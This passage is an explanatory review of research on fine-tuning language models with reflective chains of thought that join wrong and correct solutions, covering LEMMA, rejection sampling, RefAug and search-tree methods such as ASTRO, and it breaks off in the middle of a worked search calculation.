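# Training language models on reflective chains of thought built from wrong and correct solutions

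## What is a reflective chain of thought, and why train on mistakes?

A reflective chain of thought is a worked solution, written in the first person, in which the solver makes an error, notices it and goes on to reach the correct answer. Researchers assemble thousands of these texts and train language models on them, hoping the models will learn to catch their own errors on new problems. Most of this work is in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Developers usually discard wrong solutions and train only on correct ones.

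Suppose a shop cuts a price by 20%, then raises it by 20%, and the price ends at 96. What was the original price? A hasty solver assumes that the two changes cancel and answers 96. A careful solver notices that the second 20% applies to a smaller number. Together the changes multiply the price by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so the original price was 96 / 0.96 = 100. A reflective chain of thought contains both the wrong path and the correct path, linked by words in which the solver notices the mistake, whereas a direct solution contains only the correct path.

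### How a model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters on a very large body of text so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. A pretrained model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that continues a question about the capital of France with further questions about Germany and Italy.

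A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer. It helps because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Once the model has written "0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96", it only has to divide. Errors carry forward in the same way. If the model has written "the changes cancel", it is likely to answer 96. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of training on chains of thought, lists this accumulation of early errors among the main weaknesses of reasoning that only runs forward. It defines reflection as returning to an earlier, faulty step and continuing along a different path.

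Supervised fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. For a problem *x* and a response *y*, it minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

averaged over all the examples. Here $y_t$ is the response's *t*-th token, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters θ assigns. A token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gives 0.1 adds about 2.3. In training for reasoning, as Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, set it out, the response is a chain of thought followed by an answer. The loss is the same as in pretraining, Lambert notes, except that developers leave the tokens of the question out of the sum.

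The formula treats all tokens of the response alike, so ordinary fine-tuning also makes mistakes such as "the changes cancel, so the price was 96" more probable. This is an obvious worry about training on mistakes. The model also predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the example, never from tokens it would have written itself.

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model writes several attempts at each problem instead of learning from example solutions. A program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The model therefore trains on its own text, including any mistakes it makes along the way. This process repeats, often for hundreds of passes over the same problems. If all the attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, there is no difference between them to learn from, so according to Lambert many developers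 keep only problems that the starting model solves 20–80% of the time.

### Keeping only the correct solutions

Most supervised data for reasoning comes from rejection sampling. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong et al., 2026) gives the standard definition, in which a teacher model writes *K* solutions to a problem, a checker sorts them by final answer, and the student model trains only on the correct ones. Suppose a teacher attempts the price problem sixteen times and gets the correct answer, 100, in twelve solutions and 96 in the other four. The student trains on some or all of the twelve correct solutions and none of the four wrong ones.

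The method is cheap, needs no human annotation, and is still heavily used. According to Lambert, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a set of about 800,000 examples this way for R1, the open reasoning model it released in January 2025. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents in the physical world, describes making four attempts per question. About a million examples remained after filtering, and the developers used them between two rounds of reinforcement learning.

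Selecting solutions by their final answer is a rough filter, though. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *Shape of Thought* that a correct answer does not always indicate sound reasoning. They also improved models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters by training them on a stronger model's solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. They suggest this worked because model-written text is closer to what the student model would write anyway, and because many failed solutions are mostly right. Wrong solutions can therefore be useful training data even without an added reflection.

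Deng and colleagues examined the discarded solutions from one 7-billion-parameter teacher on a large set of mathematics problems. The teacher almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost always failed about 18%. Its results on the rest were mixed. Harder problems tended to produce a wider variety of wrong answers (the correlation between error rate and variety was 0.55), but on some problems the teacher failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time, which suggests a consistent misunderstanding. "The changes cancel" looks like a mistake of that sort.

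Filtering out failed runs discards more training data for agents, meaning models that act over many steps with software tools, because a large share of their runs fail on hard tasks. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of handling failed runs on a benchmark of real software repairs. Rejection sampling raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4%. Keeping the failed runs but training only on the steps that a critic model judged correct raised it by 3.7%.

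### What a clean solution leaves out

Training a student model only on solutions without mistakes wastes data. More seriously, it gives the model no example of what to write after it makes a mistake.

Researchers call the underlying mismatch exposure bias. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the expert's text, however bad its previous guess was, but in use it must continue from its own output. A student model that has just written "the changes cancel" must continue from a sentence that appears in none of its training examples. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) concludes that such a model "never learns to recover from failure".

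*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter student's next-token probabilities after its teacher's text with those after its own text, and found that the gap generally widened as the reasoning got longer. This is evidence that the student drifts from its teacher, but weaker evidence that its errors grow, since a student can drift from its teacher's wording and still be right.

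A popular argument seems to overstate how quickly errors compound in long reasoning. If each step is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a hundred steps are all right only 37% of the time, which makes long reasoning look hopeless. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the independence assumption. A transformer, the standard design of language model, can draw on everything it has already written, and error rates sometimes fall along a text. Taking the majority answer of several attempts also works well, which would be odd if errors compounded uniformly. This objection seems right to me, but it doesn't change the narrower problem that clean solutions did not teach the model whatever ability it has to recover from mistakes.

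*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) formalizes that complaint as a theorem about a toy model in which reasoning is a walk through a graph. The walk first reaches a fork with *W* branches, one of which leads to the target. Each branch is a chain of *K* "diamonds", each a pair of points joined by *L* parallel edges. Before fine-tuning, the model picks uniformly among the available edges.

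Fine-tuning on shortest paths trains only the forward moves. A model that has reached the end of a wrong branch has to walk back through all *K* diamonds, and fine-tuning has left its probabilities for those moves uniform. After it crosses each diamond on the way back, one edge leads on towards the fork and *L* edges lead back towards the dead end, so it turns round with probability *L*/(*L*+1). Its training then takes it forward to the dead end again. The expected time to reach the target grows in proportion to *W* × *L*^*K*. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for length, trains the model on its own failed walks and reduces the time to the order of *W* × *K*. For three branches of three diamonds with five edges each, *W* × *L*^*K* is 375 and *W* × *K* is 9.

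Wei and Kim also used ordinary supervised learning to fine-tune a fresh model on walks from the model trained with reinforcement learning, and it learned to backtrack just as efficiently. In this setting, the problem is therefore the clean examples, not supervised fine-tuning itself. This is the best available theoretical support for putting mistakes into the data. But the toy model chooses each move from its current edge alone, while a language model can use the whole text and has already seen people correct themselves in its pretraining data. The walks used for fine-tuning also came from a model that had learned to backtrack, and the theorem does not cover texts assembled from separate wrong and correct solutions.

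Results from experiments on real models are less clear-cut. *BODHI* (2026) tested models in dead ends where the only way to reach the goal was to reverse the last move. A distilled version of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 gave the reversing move an average probability of 0.007. A version trained with reinforcement learning gave it 0.154, which is much higher but still low. For supervised data, the survey by Yu and colleagues reports that keeping erroneous steps may help a model learn to verify and backtrack, but that imitating "aha moments" may lower performance.

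### Where the method stands in 2026

Text containing wrong turns can be assembled, but it can also come from reinforcement learning or from distillation, in which a student model trains on the output of a stronger one. Lambert describes the core step in building a reasoning model as either a large run of reinforcement learning or a large round of fine-tuning on text from a model that has already been through such a run. Many developers combine the two, and some now add a stage in which several specialist teachers guide a single student on text that the student writes itself. Both *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describe such pipelines.

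A strong reasoning model's samples already contain mistakes and corrections, so a developer who can sample from one has less reason to construct them. But constructing them lets a researcher choose the mistake, the wording of the correction and the solution that follows, and change one while holding the others fixed. This makes the method useful for experiments even where it is no longer the best way to get a high score.

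It is not publicly known whether the leading laboratories use such texts. Lambert observes that they do not release full details of their training, and even the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* leaves out what data went into its first two stages. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

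### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments for reflective chains of thought usually combine several claims, and one can be true without the others. For example, *LEMMA* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that its data raise accuracy and that the trained model corrects its own errors without outside help.

**Training on reflective chains of thought raises accuracy.** Deng and colleagues tested this by training copies of a model with and without the mistakes, using the same problems and correct solutions for both. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, including the mistakes raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 6.1 points with 15,000 examples and by about 3 points with 100,000. However, the examples with mistakes are longer, so the models trained on them also saw more text.

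Accuracy can rise after training because the student gets more answers right on the first attempt, so a better score alone does not show that self-correction caused the gain. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined eight reasoning models and found that reflections written after a first answer rarely changed it. When they fine-tuned models on texts with more reflection, the gain came mainly from better first answers. Testing whether self-correction raises accuracy requires comparing the answers before and after reflection.

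A written correction is faithful if it gives a true account of the computation behind the output. Suppose the student model writes 96, then "wait, the second 20% applies to a smaller price", then 100. Its computation may have favoured 100 all along, and it may have written 96 only because its training texts put a wrong answer first. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether this happened, but it is plausible. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites experiments that recovered the correct answer from a model's intermediate layers more than 80% of the time when its written answer was wrong.

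## How are one wrong and one correct solution joined into a single text?

Joining a wrong solution to a correct one requires deciding where the mistakes come from, how much of the wrong path to keep, what the solver writes on noticing the error, and where the correct path begins. Pan and colleagues specify each of these choices for LEMMA and test several of them separately, so their method is worth following in detail.

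They started from the training problems of two standard benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The main student was LLaMA3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each finished text has the form

$$\tau^r = \tau^b_{\text{sub}} \oplus RP \oplus \tau^g,$$

where ⊕ means writing one piece of text after another. Here $\tau^b_{\text{sub}}$ is the wrong path, cut off just after its first wrong step, *RP* is a reflection phrase, and $\tau^g$ is the correct path. If the solver takes *k* correct steps before going wrong, the cut path is $(s^g_1, \dots, s^g_k, s^b_1)$, with *g* for good steps and *b* for the bad one.

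### Collecting the mistakes

Some of the mistakes come from the student model, LLaMA3-8B, which attempts the training problems and has its wrong solutions added to a pool. The main setting to choose is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Other researchers have raised it to 1.0 or more to get more varied mistakes, but Pan and colleagues found that this produces nonsense the model hardly ever writes in normal use. At 0.9, LLaMA3-8B answered a question about the product of three decimals by discussing whether the operation was really multiplication. They therefore kept the temperature at 0.7.

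A lower temperature gives less variety, so GPT-4o supplied further mistakes on purpose. To choose realistic ones, Pan and colleagues first had GPT-4o classify the errors that four models made on the MATH test problems. For LLaMA3-8B, 48.6% were misreadings of the question, 25.3% were formulas used where they do not apply, 15.3% were slips in calculation and 8.6% were confusions between similar concepts. The other three models had much the same mix. (Taking these frequencies from the test set is a little untidy, but knowing only the mix of error types could hardly inflate a score.)

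The researchers then sampled an error type for each problem and told GPT-4o to act as a careless student. The prompt contained the problem, its reference solution and a description of the error type. GPT-4o had to make a mistake that even an intelligent student might make, then continue to a wrong answer without correcting the mistake. It also marked the first wrong step.

### Cutting the wrong path and adding the correction

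For the price problem, a complete wrong solution might be: "Let the original price be P. The shop cuts it by 20%, then raises it by 20%. The two changes cancel. So the final price equals P. The original price was 96." The first wrong step is "The two changes cancel", so LEMMA drops the two sentences after it. The aim is to teach the student to notice an error before building on it.

The teacher can then repair the wrong step and carry on from there, which Pan and colleagues call "Fix & Continue". The joined text would read like this, with the reflection phrase in italics:

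> Let the original price be P. The shop cuts it by 20%, then raises it by 20%. The two changes cancel. *Wait, this doesn't seem right. Let's pause and consider this:* the rise applies to the reduced price, so it is smaller than the cut. After the cut the price is 0.8P, and after the rise it is 1.2 × 0.8P = 0.96P. So 0.96P = 96, and P = 100.

Alternatively, the teacher can criticise the attempt and solve the problem again by another method, which they call "Fresh & Restart":

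> Let the original price be P. The shop cuts it by 20%, then raises it by 20%. The two changes cancel. *Wait, maybe there's something wrong. Let's pause and reconsider.* The cut and the rise are percentages of different prices. Let's work backwards instead. The price was 96 after a rise of 20%, so before the rise it was 96 / 1.2 = 80. That was the price after a cut of 20%, so the original price was 80 / 0.8 = 100.

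The correct path is a complete solution when it follows a restart, but only the second half of one when it follows a fix, because it then relies on the P introduced in the wrong attempt.

Restarts are meant for attempts that use a poor method. Pan and colleagues give the example of finding x³ + y³ when x + y = √3 and x² + y² = 5. A student might solve a quadratic equation for x and get the root wrong. Even after correcting the root, the student would still have to cube two awkward expressions. A student who starts again can square x + y to find that xy = −1, then use the formula for a sum of cubes to get √3 × (5 + 1) = 6√3.

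The teacher, GPT-4o, writes out the whole text, rather than a program joining the three pieces in the formula. GPT-4o copies the attempt up to and including the first wrong step, inserts one of thirteen stock phrases, such as the two in italics above, and then writes the correction. The prompt includes the reference solution only for a fix, not for a restart, but in both cases GPT-4o must write as though a student had found the mistake unaided. It then adds transitions to smooth the text, and a filter keeps only the texts that end in the correct answer. Each mistake goes through both kinds of correction once, and the resulting set contains 88,900 texts.

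Because the filter checks only the final answer, a text would pass even if its reflection blamed the wrong step.

*SkillFactory* (Sprague, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds the joined texts from the model's own output, without a stronger teacher. The model makes 64 attempts at each problem and writes four reflections on each attempt, every one ending in a verdict on whether the attempt is correct. A program discards the reflections whose verdict is wrong. It then strings several attempts together, each with its reflection, adds linking phrases such as "Let me reconsider", and always puts a correct attempt last. These texts keep the wrong attempts whole, and some also contain a correct attempt that the model approves before trying again. Sprague and colleagues used fine-tuning on these texts to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, and did not expect it to raise accuracy by itself. Other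 researchers take their wrong paths from search trees, which contain many failed branches for each problem.

### What the joined texts achieved

Pan and colleagues trained copies of LLaMA3-8B on different sets of solutions to the same problems and tested them on new problems. The scores are percentages of correct answers on a single attempt.

| Training set | Examples | Tokens per example | MATH | GSM8K |
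|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions supplied with the benchmarks | 15,000 | 243 | 19.3 | 65.5 |
| The student's own correct solutions | 86,500 | 173 | 21.1 | 67.3 |
| Ordinary solutions from GPT-4o | 88,600 | 620 | 31.8 | 72.1 |
| LEMMA | 88,900 | 623 | 38.3 | 79.2 |

The comparison with GPT-4o's ordinary solutions matters most, because GPT-4o is the teacher in both cases. LEMMA scores 6.5 points higher on MATH. The two training sets have the same number of examples, and their total lengths are within about 1% of each other, so length does not explain the gap.

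The amount of text may also explain part of other gaps in the same study. When Pan and colleagues extended LEMMA to about 404,000 examples, using new problems from an existing collection called MetaMath, the score on MATH rose to 42.3. Training on MetaMath itself, with 395,000 examples, gave 34.1, but the LEMMA texts were on average 2.4 times as long. Likewise, the student's own correct solutions contain barely a quarter as much text as LEMMA, and a weaker model wrote them.

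LEMMA and GPT-4o's ordinary solutions may also differ in quality. Pan and colleagues describe an answer filter for LEMMA but mention none for the ordinary solutions. If they kept GPT-4o's wrong solutions in the ordinary set, some of the 6.5 points come from LEMMA having fewer wrong answers.

The advantage holds across models. On MATH, LEMMA beat training on GPT-4o's ordinary solutions by 3.6 points for Mistral-7B, 5.1 for DeepSeekMath-7B and 9.3 for Qwen2-Math-7B, even though the student mistakes in the data all came from LLaMA3-8B. LLaMA3-8B still reached 36.4 when an open 70-billion-parameter teacher replaced GPT-4o, so the gain does not depend on GPT-4o.

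Joining the two solutions also seems to matter. An earlier method called mistake tuning trains the student on wrong and correct solutions as separate examples, each with a label at the front. Pan and colleagues rebuilt it with GPT-4o and got 25.5 on MATH, which is lower than the score from training on ordinary solutions. They do not give the size of the mistake-tuning training set, so the comparison is only suggestive.

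Taking the majority answer of 32 attempts raised the LEMMA-trained model's score on MATH from 38.3 to 53.1, while the model trained on GPT-4o's ordinary solutions rose only from 31.8 to 38.8. Apparently the LEMMA-trained model can reach the right answer to many problems that it gets wrong on its most probable attempt.

The gap also widened as Pan and colleagues added more data, but in the comparison by Deng and colleagues, the benefit of including mistakes shrank with more data. It is not clear why the trends differ.

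None of these scores shows that the student corrects itself. Pan and colleagues print several of the trained model's solutions, and some contain real corrections. Given two ages in the ratio 7:11 that add up to 162, the model set up a wrong equation, got a fractional age, wrote that ages should be whole numbers, then started again and solved the problem. In another solution, it correctly worked out the cost of three kinds of pastry, wrote that it had made a mistake in the previous step, and then added up the same costs. On a geometry problem, it derived an area of 25√2, then one of 50, and finally gave 25, which is correct but doesn't follow from anything in the text.

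### Removing one part at a time

An ablation removes one part of a method to see how much worse the result becomes. Pan and colleagues did this for three parts of LEMMA, again with LLaMA3-8B. In the versions marked "equal size", they generated more texts to bring the training set back to about 90,000.

| Version of LEMMA | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 38.3 | 79.2 |
| No restarts, equal size | 34.1 | 75.7 |
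| No deliberate errors from the teacher, equal size | 32.1 | 74.3 |
| No cut at the first wrong step | 22.8 | 69.4 |

Leaving the wrong solution uncut does by far the most damage. The student then trains on texts that continue from a mistake to a wrong answer before correcting it, and its score on MATH falls to only 3.5 points above that of a model trained on the benchmark's own solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning makes every token of the response more probable, so the extra wrong steps probably do harm by themselves.

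The test conditions may exaggerate the effect, however. Pan and colleagues limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. Their normal texts average 623 tokens, and a student that has learned to finish a wrong solution before starting a correct one may reach the limit on a hard problem before it finishes the correct one. They report neither the length of the uncut texts nor how many answers hit the limit. But the score also fell by almost 10 points on GSM8K, where solutions are short enough that the limit should seldom matter.

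More surprisingly, nearly all of LEMMA's gain on MATH seems to depend on the deliberate mistakes that GPT-4o invented. With only the student's own mistakes, LEMMA scores 32.1, barely above the 31.8 from training on GPT-4o's ordinary solutions, which contain no mistakes.

Pan and colleagues attribute this to variety, since the student's own errors cover a narrower range. But removing the deliberate errors also changes which problems are in the data. GPT-4o can invent a mistake for any problem, while the student's own mistakes exist only for problems it sometimes gets wrong, so the equal-size version has to draw more texts from each of fewer problems. Experiments that hold the problems fixed are needed to determine whether a student learns more from its own mistakes or from another model's.

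Removing restarts from the training data lowers the score on MATH by about 4 points, and adding more fixes does not make up for it. The restart prompt told GPT-4o to use another method, however, so removing restarts also removes many alternative solutions. The student could therefore have benefited from seeing two ways to solve a problem, such as the price problem, rather than from learning when to abandon one of them.

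### Hard problems as a rival explanation

The choice of problems may also account for much of LEMMA's lead over training on GPT-4o's ordinary solutions. A student model makes more mistakes on hard problems, so a set built partly from its mistakes contains more texts about hard problems. The set of ordinary solutions has about six per problem on average, and Pan and colleagues don't mention including more for hard problems.

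*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this can matter, using only correct solutions. It started from a flaw in ordinary rejection sampling: if a teacher makes the same number of attempts at every problem, easy problems end up with many correct solutions and hard ones with few or none. In one widely used collection, about half of the hardest MATH training problems had received no new solution.

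DART-Math keeps sampling until each problem has enough correct solutions, with a quota proportional to how often the teacher fails. The hardest problems get 192 each. The teacher, an open mathematics model called DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, made about 150 million attempts to build the weighted set, DART-Math-Hard. LLaMA3-8B scored 46.6 on MATH after training on 585,000 of these correct solutions, compared with 39.7 after training on a similar number from ordinary rejection sampling by the same teacher. Changing the mix of problems therefore raised the score by 6.9 points, slightly more than LEMMA's whole lead over GPT-4o's ordinary solutions.

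Pan and colleagues themselves compared LEMMA with a subset of DART-Math-Hard. The subset had 90,700 examples, about as many as LEMMA, and contained no mistakes or reflections. LLaMA3-8B trained on it scored 42.6 on MATH, clearly better than the 38.3 for LEMMA.

LEMMA-Hard applies the same idea to LEMMA. It contains *f* × 20 reflective texts for each problem that LLaMA3-8B fails at a rate of *f*, so a problem that the model fails 60% of the time gets twelve. Half of its 90,700 texts contain the student's own mistakes, and half contain the teacher's.

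| Training set, about 90,000 examples | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LEMMA | 38.3 | 79.2 |
| DART-Math-Hard, reduced | 42.6 | 81.7 |
| LEMMA-Hard | 44.8 | 83.1 |

When both sets favour hard problems, reflective texts lead by 2.2 points on MATH and 1.4 on GSM8K. This is probably a better estimate of what the mistakes contribute than the original 6.5 points, but the two sets come from different teachers. GPT-4o's solutions may be better or worse for teaching LLaMA3-8B than DeepSeekMath-7B-RL's, regardless of any mistakes in them. Pan and colleagues decline to treat DART-Math as directly comparable, and they do not give the length of its solutions, so the amount of text may also differ.

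The comparison lacks a set of GPT-4o's ordinary solutions with the same weighting as LEMMA-Hard and the same total length. Deng and colleagues did hold the problems and correct solutions fixed, and they found a gain of similar size with their larger training set, though from longer texts. Joining mistakes to corrections probably helps these models a little at this scale, but LEMMA's headline comparison probably overstates the benefit.

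### Models that can already follow instructions

LLaMA3-8B is a pretrained model, so training on any good set of worked solutions can improve it a lot. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports a test of LEMMA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. After training with LEMMA, its score fell from 50.4 to 48.5 on MATH and from 86.2 to 83.3 on GSM8K.

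The LEMMA-trained model did flag about half of its incorrect steps. A version trained with a rival method, which rewards the model for preferring a corrected step to an uncorrected one, flagged only about a third but scored 51.7 on MATH, so noticing more errors evidently did not lead to more right answers. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* suggests that supervised fine-tuning makes a model correct itself too readily, following a template even where nothing is wrong. The solution about the pastries looks like an example. Qiu and Agarwal (2026) report a similar result from a small pilot in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. They trained Qwen3 models on verified corrections, and the models learned to predict the corrections but did not recover from errors more reliably.

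### Reflection with no mistake in it

The word "reflection" has a different meaning in RefAug, a method from Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Beyond The Answer*. They start from a correct solution and append a passage in which GPT-4-turbo solves the problem in another way and then takes the idea further. This follow-up is either a general form of the problem or a harder problem of the same kind. For the price problem, the training text might be:

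> After both changes the price is 1.2 × 0.8P = 0.96P. So 0.96P = 96, and P = 100. *Reflection:* Working backwards gives the same result, since 96 / 1.2 = 80 and 80 / 0.8 = 100. In general, a cut and a rise by the same fraction r multiply a price by (1 − r)(1 + r) = 1 − r². If the final price is F, the original price was F / (1 − r²).

The training text contains no errors to correct. The student trains on all of it, but in use, a program stops the student as soon as it writes "Reflection:", so it never produces the second part. Training on that part can therefore help only by improving the answer before it.

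Zhang and colleagues found that adding reflections gave an average gain of 7.2 points over fine-tuning on the original solutions alone, across seven sets of mathematics problems and two student models. Since the reflections also add text from a strong teacher, a fairer comparison is with other uses of the same teacher. Mistral-7B averaged 47.9 after training on a training set that contained new answers written by GPT-4-turbo. Adding a second round of new answers raised this to 51.7, while adding reflections to the first round raised it to 56.8.

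Adding more reasoning about the same problem after the answer in a training text can therefore improve a student's first answer, even if the student never sees an error. LEMMA's texts also contain extra reasoning, which may account for some of their effect. When Pan and colleagues enlarged RefAug to about 90,000 examples and used GPT-4o as the teacher, LLaMA3-8B scored 34.2 on MATH, 4.1 points below LEMMA, although the RefAug texts were longer, at 770 tokens on average. But the enlarged RefAug set has six examples for every training problem, easy or hard, so the choice of problems could again account for some of the difference.

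RefAug did almost as well as LEMMA on the error-correction test in the MathChat benchmark, where the model has to find and correct the mistake in a wrong solution it is given. Zhang and colleagues raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.7 to 73.0 with no mistakes in the training data. For LLaMA3-8B, Pan and colleagues report 84.7 with LEMMA, 83.8 with the enlarged RefAug and 80.0 with GPT-4o's ordinary solutions. A model can evidently gain most of the skill needed to correct a mistake on request by learning to solve the problems properly. The test does not measure whether a model can notice its own mistake without being told that there is one, which is harder.

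## How is a whole search tree turned into one chain of thought?

A search tree combines many attempts at one problem that share some of their steps. The problem is at the root, each node below it adds a reasoning step, and each branch ends at a final answer or a dead end. LEMMA has a teacher write a correction for a wrong attempt, but a tree already contains wrong and correct endings and the step where they diverge. To make a training text, a program chooses a route that visits some wrong endings before a correct one, then writes out every step, including each return to an earlier step.

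### Writing out a search

The idea is easiest to see in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives the example of making 10 from 2, 3 and 5. A depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, runs as follows:

> 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10. 3 + 10 = 13, wrong. 10 − 3 = 7, wrong. Back to the start.
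>
> 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 5 and 6. 5 + 6 = 11, wrong. 6 − 5 = 1, wrong. Back to the start.
>
> 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5. 5 + 5 = 10, the target.

A direct solution would contain only the last line. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns more from the full search or from the direct solution. They generated 500,000 problems with four numbers each and searched for solutions with twelve simple programs that differed in how they chose the next branch. They then trained one small model from scratch on the written-out searches and another on the direct solutions, for the same number of training steps. The model trained on searches solved 51.3% of new problems, and the model trained on direct solutions solved 25.7%.

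The model trained on searches did better, even though only 57% of those searches reached the target. Its training data therefore contained about 285,000 correct solutions, compared with 500,000 for the other model.

However, Countdown suits this method unusually well because the model can tell that a branch has failed by comparing two numbers, whereas a wrong answer to a word problem often looks like a right one. A model that writes out a search also gets many more tries than a model trained on direct solutions, which has to pick the right first operation immediately. For one problem that Gandhi and colleagues print, the direct solution has three operations and the search has 31. Part of the gap therefore comes from how much text each model writes when it is tested.

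Gandhi and colleagues then trained the search model further, rewarding it for correct solutions, and its accuracy rose by another 5 or 6 points. It could now solve about 36% of a sample of training problems on which the original search had failed, but only about 4% of problems that none of the twelve programs could solve.

### From a number game to mathematics

In Countdown a program can list every legal move, but in mathematics a language model has to propose the next steps. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) tried this in *O1 Replication Journey*, in the weeks after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. They contrasted their approach, "journey learning", with "shortcut learning", which trains on direct solutions.

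They explored several ways of getting texts that include wrong turns. In one, a model chose at each point whether to continue, reflect or go back. In another, a reasoning model debated a critic model, and in a third, people wrote down everything they tried while solving a problem. The reported experiment used tree search.

A mathematics model with 7 billion parameters proposed the steps. Continuing every step in three ways to a depth of ten would produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 steps at the last level alone, so OpenAI's o1-mini judged each step and the search extended only a few of the correct ones. A program then followed a path through the finished tree to the correct answer. At each step on that path, it could make one detour into a wrong branch, follow it to the end and come back. Wherever o1-mini had marked a step as wrong, the program inserted o1-mini's explanation as the reflection.

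Models trained on these raw drafts did poorly. Qin and colleagues then had GPT-4o smooth the drafts while keeping every step, including the wrong ones. They fine-tuned two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model separately on 327 of the smoothed texts and on 327 direct solutions from the same trees. On 500 MATH problems, the first version scored 47.0 after training on the smoothed texts and 38.6 after training on the direct solutions. The second version scored 42.8 and 34.8, respectively.

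A gain of 8 points from 327 examples is surprisingly large, but the two training sets differ in more than their wrong turns. The reflective texts contain o1-mini's explanations and GPT-4o's prose, and Qin and colleagues don't mention rewriting the direct solutions in this way. Training on the raw drafts, which had the wrong turns but not the smoothing, worked poorly, so the smoothing evidently mattered a lot.

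In one solution, the trained model made a useful correction but misidentified the error. The problem was to find two unknown coefficients, *a* and *b*, in a product of polynomials. A slip in one equation gave *a* = −3.5. The model detected that this contradicted another equation, wrote "Wait a second", and switched to the correct value, −3. But it identified that other equation as the mistake, although it was correct, and never found the slip in the first.

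In January 2025, Xiang, Snell and colleagues criticized textbooks too, in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, for presenting clean solutions without the failed approaches that came before them. They called the missing text "Meta Chain-of-Thought" and proposed to generate it by writing out tree searches.

They demonstrated this on a single hard problem, which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had solved in 8 of 128 attempts. To judge each partial solution, they had a model complete it 128 times and counted the correct answers. One tree took up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100. At that price, the roughly 20,000 trees needed for a training set like the one described below would cost $2 million.

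The resulting text was also poor, full of backtracking and repetition, and the search sometimes abandoned a partial solution even when all 128 completions had been correct. Xiang and colleagues suspected that the cause was the part of the search rule that rewards exploring new branches. A best-first search, which always extends the most promising partial solution, used less computation and backtracked mainly at a few key steps.

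### How ASTRO grows a tree

Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) carried out the plan at scale at Meta in *ASTRO*. They used the company's Llama 3 models because other open models, including those that most groups start from, already reflect on their work before any special training, which makes it hard to tell what the new data contributed.

The teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, builds each tree by Monte Carlo tree search. One round of the search has four stages:

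1. Starting from the root, the search moves down the tree, choosing one existing step at a time, until it reaches a partial solution that it has not yet extended.
2. The teacher proposes eight possible next steps.
3. For each proposed step, the teacher completes the solution 16 times, and a program records the share of correct final answers.
4. The program uses these shares to update the values of all the steps on the way back up to the root.

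At the first stage, the search chooses the step *a* from the partial solution *S* that has the highest value of

$$Q(S,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid S)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(S)}}{1+N(S,a)}.$$

Here *Q* is the average value of the step *a* so far, $\pi(a \mid S)$ is the probability the teacher gives it, *N*(*S*) is the number of visits to the partial solution *S*, and *N*(*S*, *a*) is the number of times the search has taken this step from there. The constant *c*, which Kim and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the search explores.

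Take the price problem again, with two possible steps after "Let the original price be P". Suppose the teacher gives "The two changes cancel" a probability of 0.6, and only one in eight of its completions ends in the correct answer, so *Q* = 0.125. The alternative, working out the price after both changes, has a probability of 0.4 and *Q* = 0.75. After four visits to the partial solution, one of which went on to the bad step and two to the good one, the rule gives

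- bad step: 0.125 + 0.6 × 2/2 = 0.73
- good step: 0.75 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 1.02

and the search takes the good step. If the values of *Q* stay the same and the search keeps taking the good step, then after 16 visits, 14 of them to the good step, the rule gives

- bad step: 0.125 + 0.6 × 4/2 = 1.33
- good step: 0.75 + 0.4 × 4/15 = 0.86

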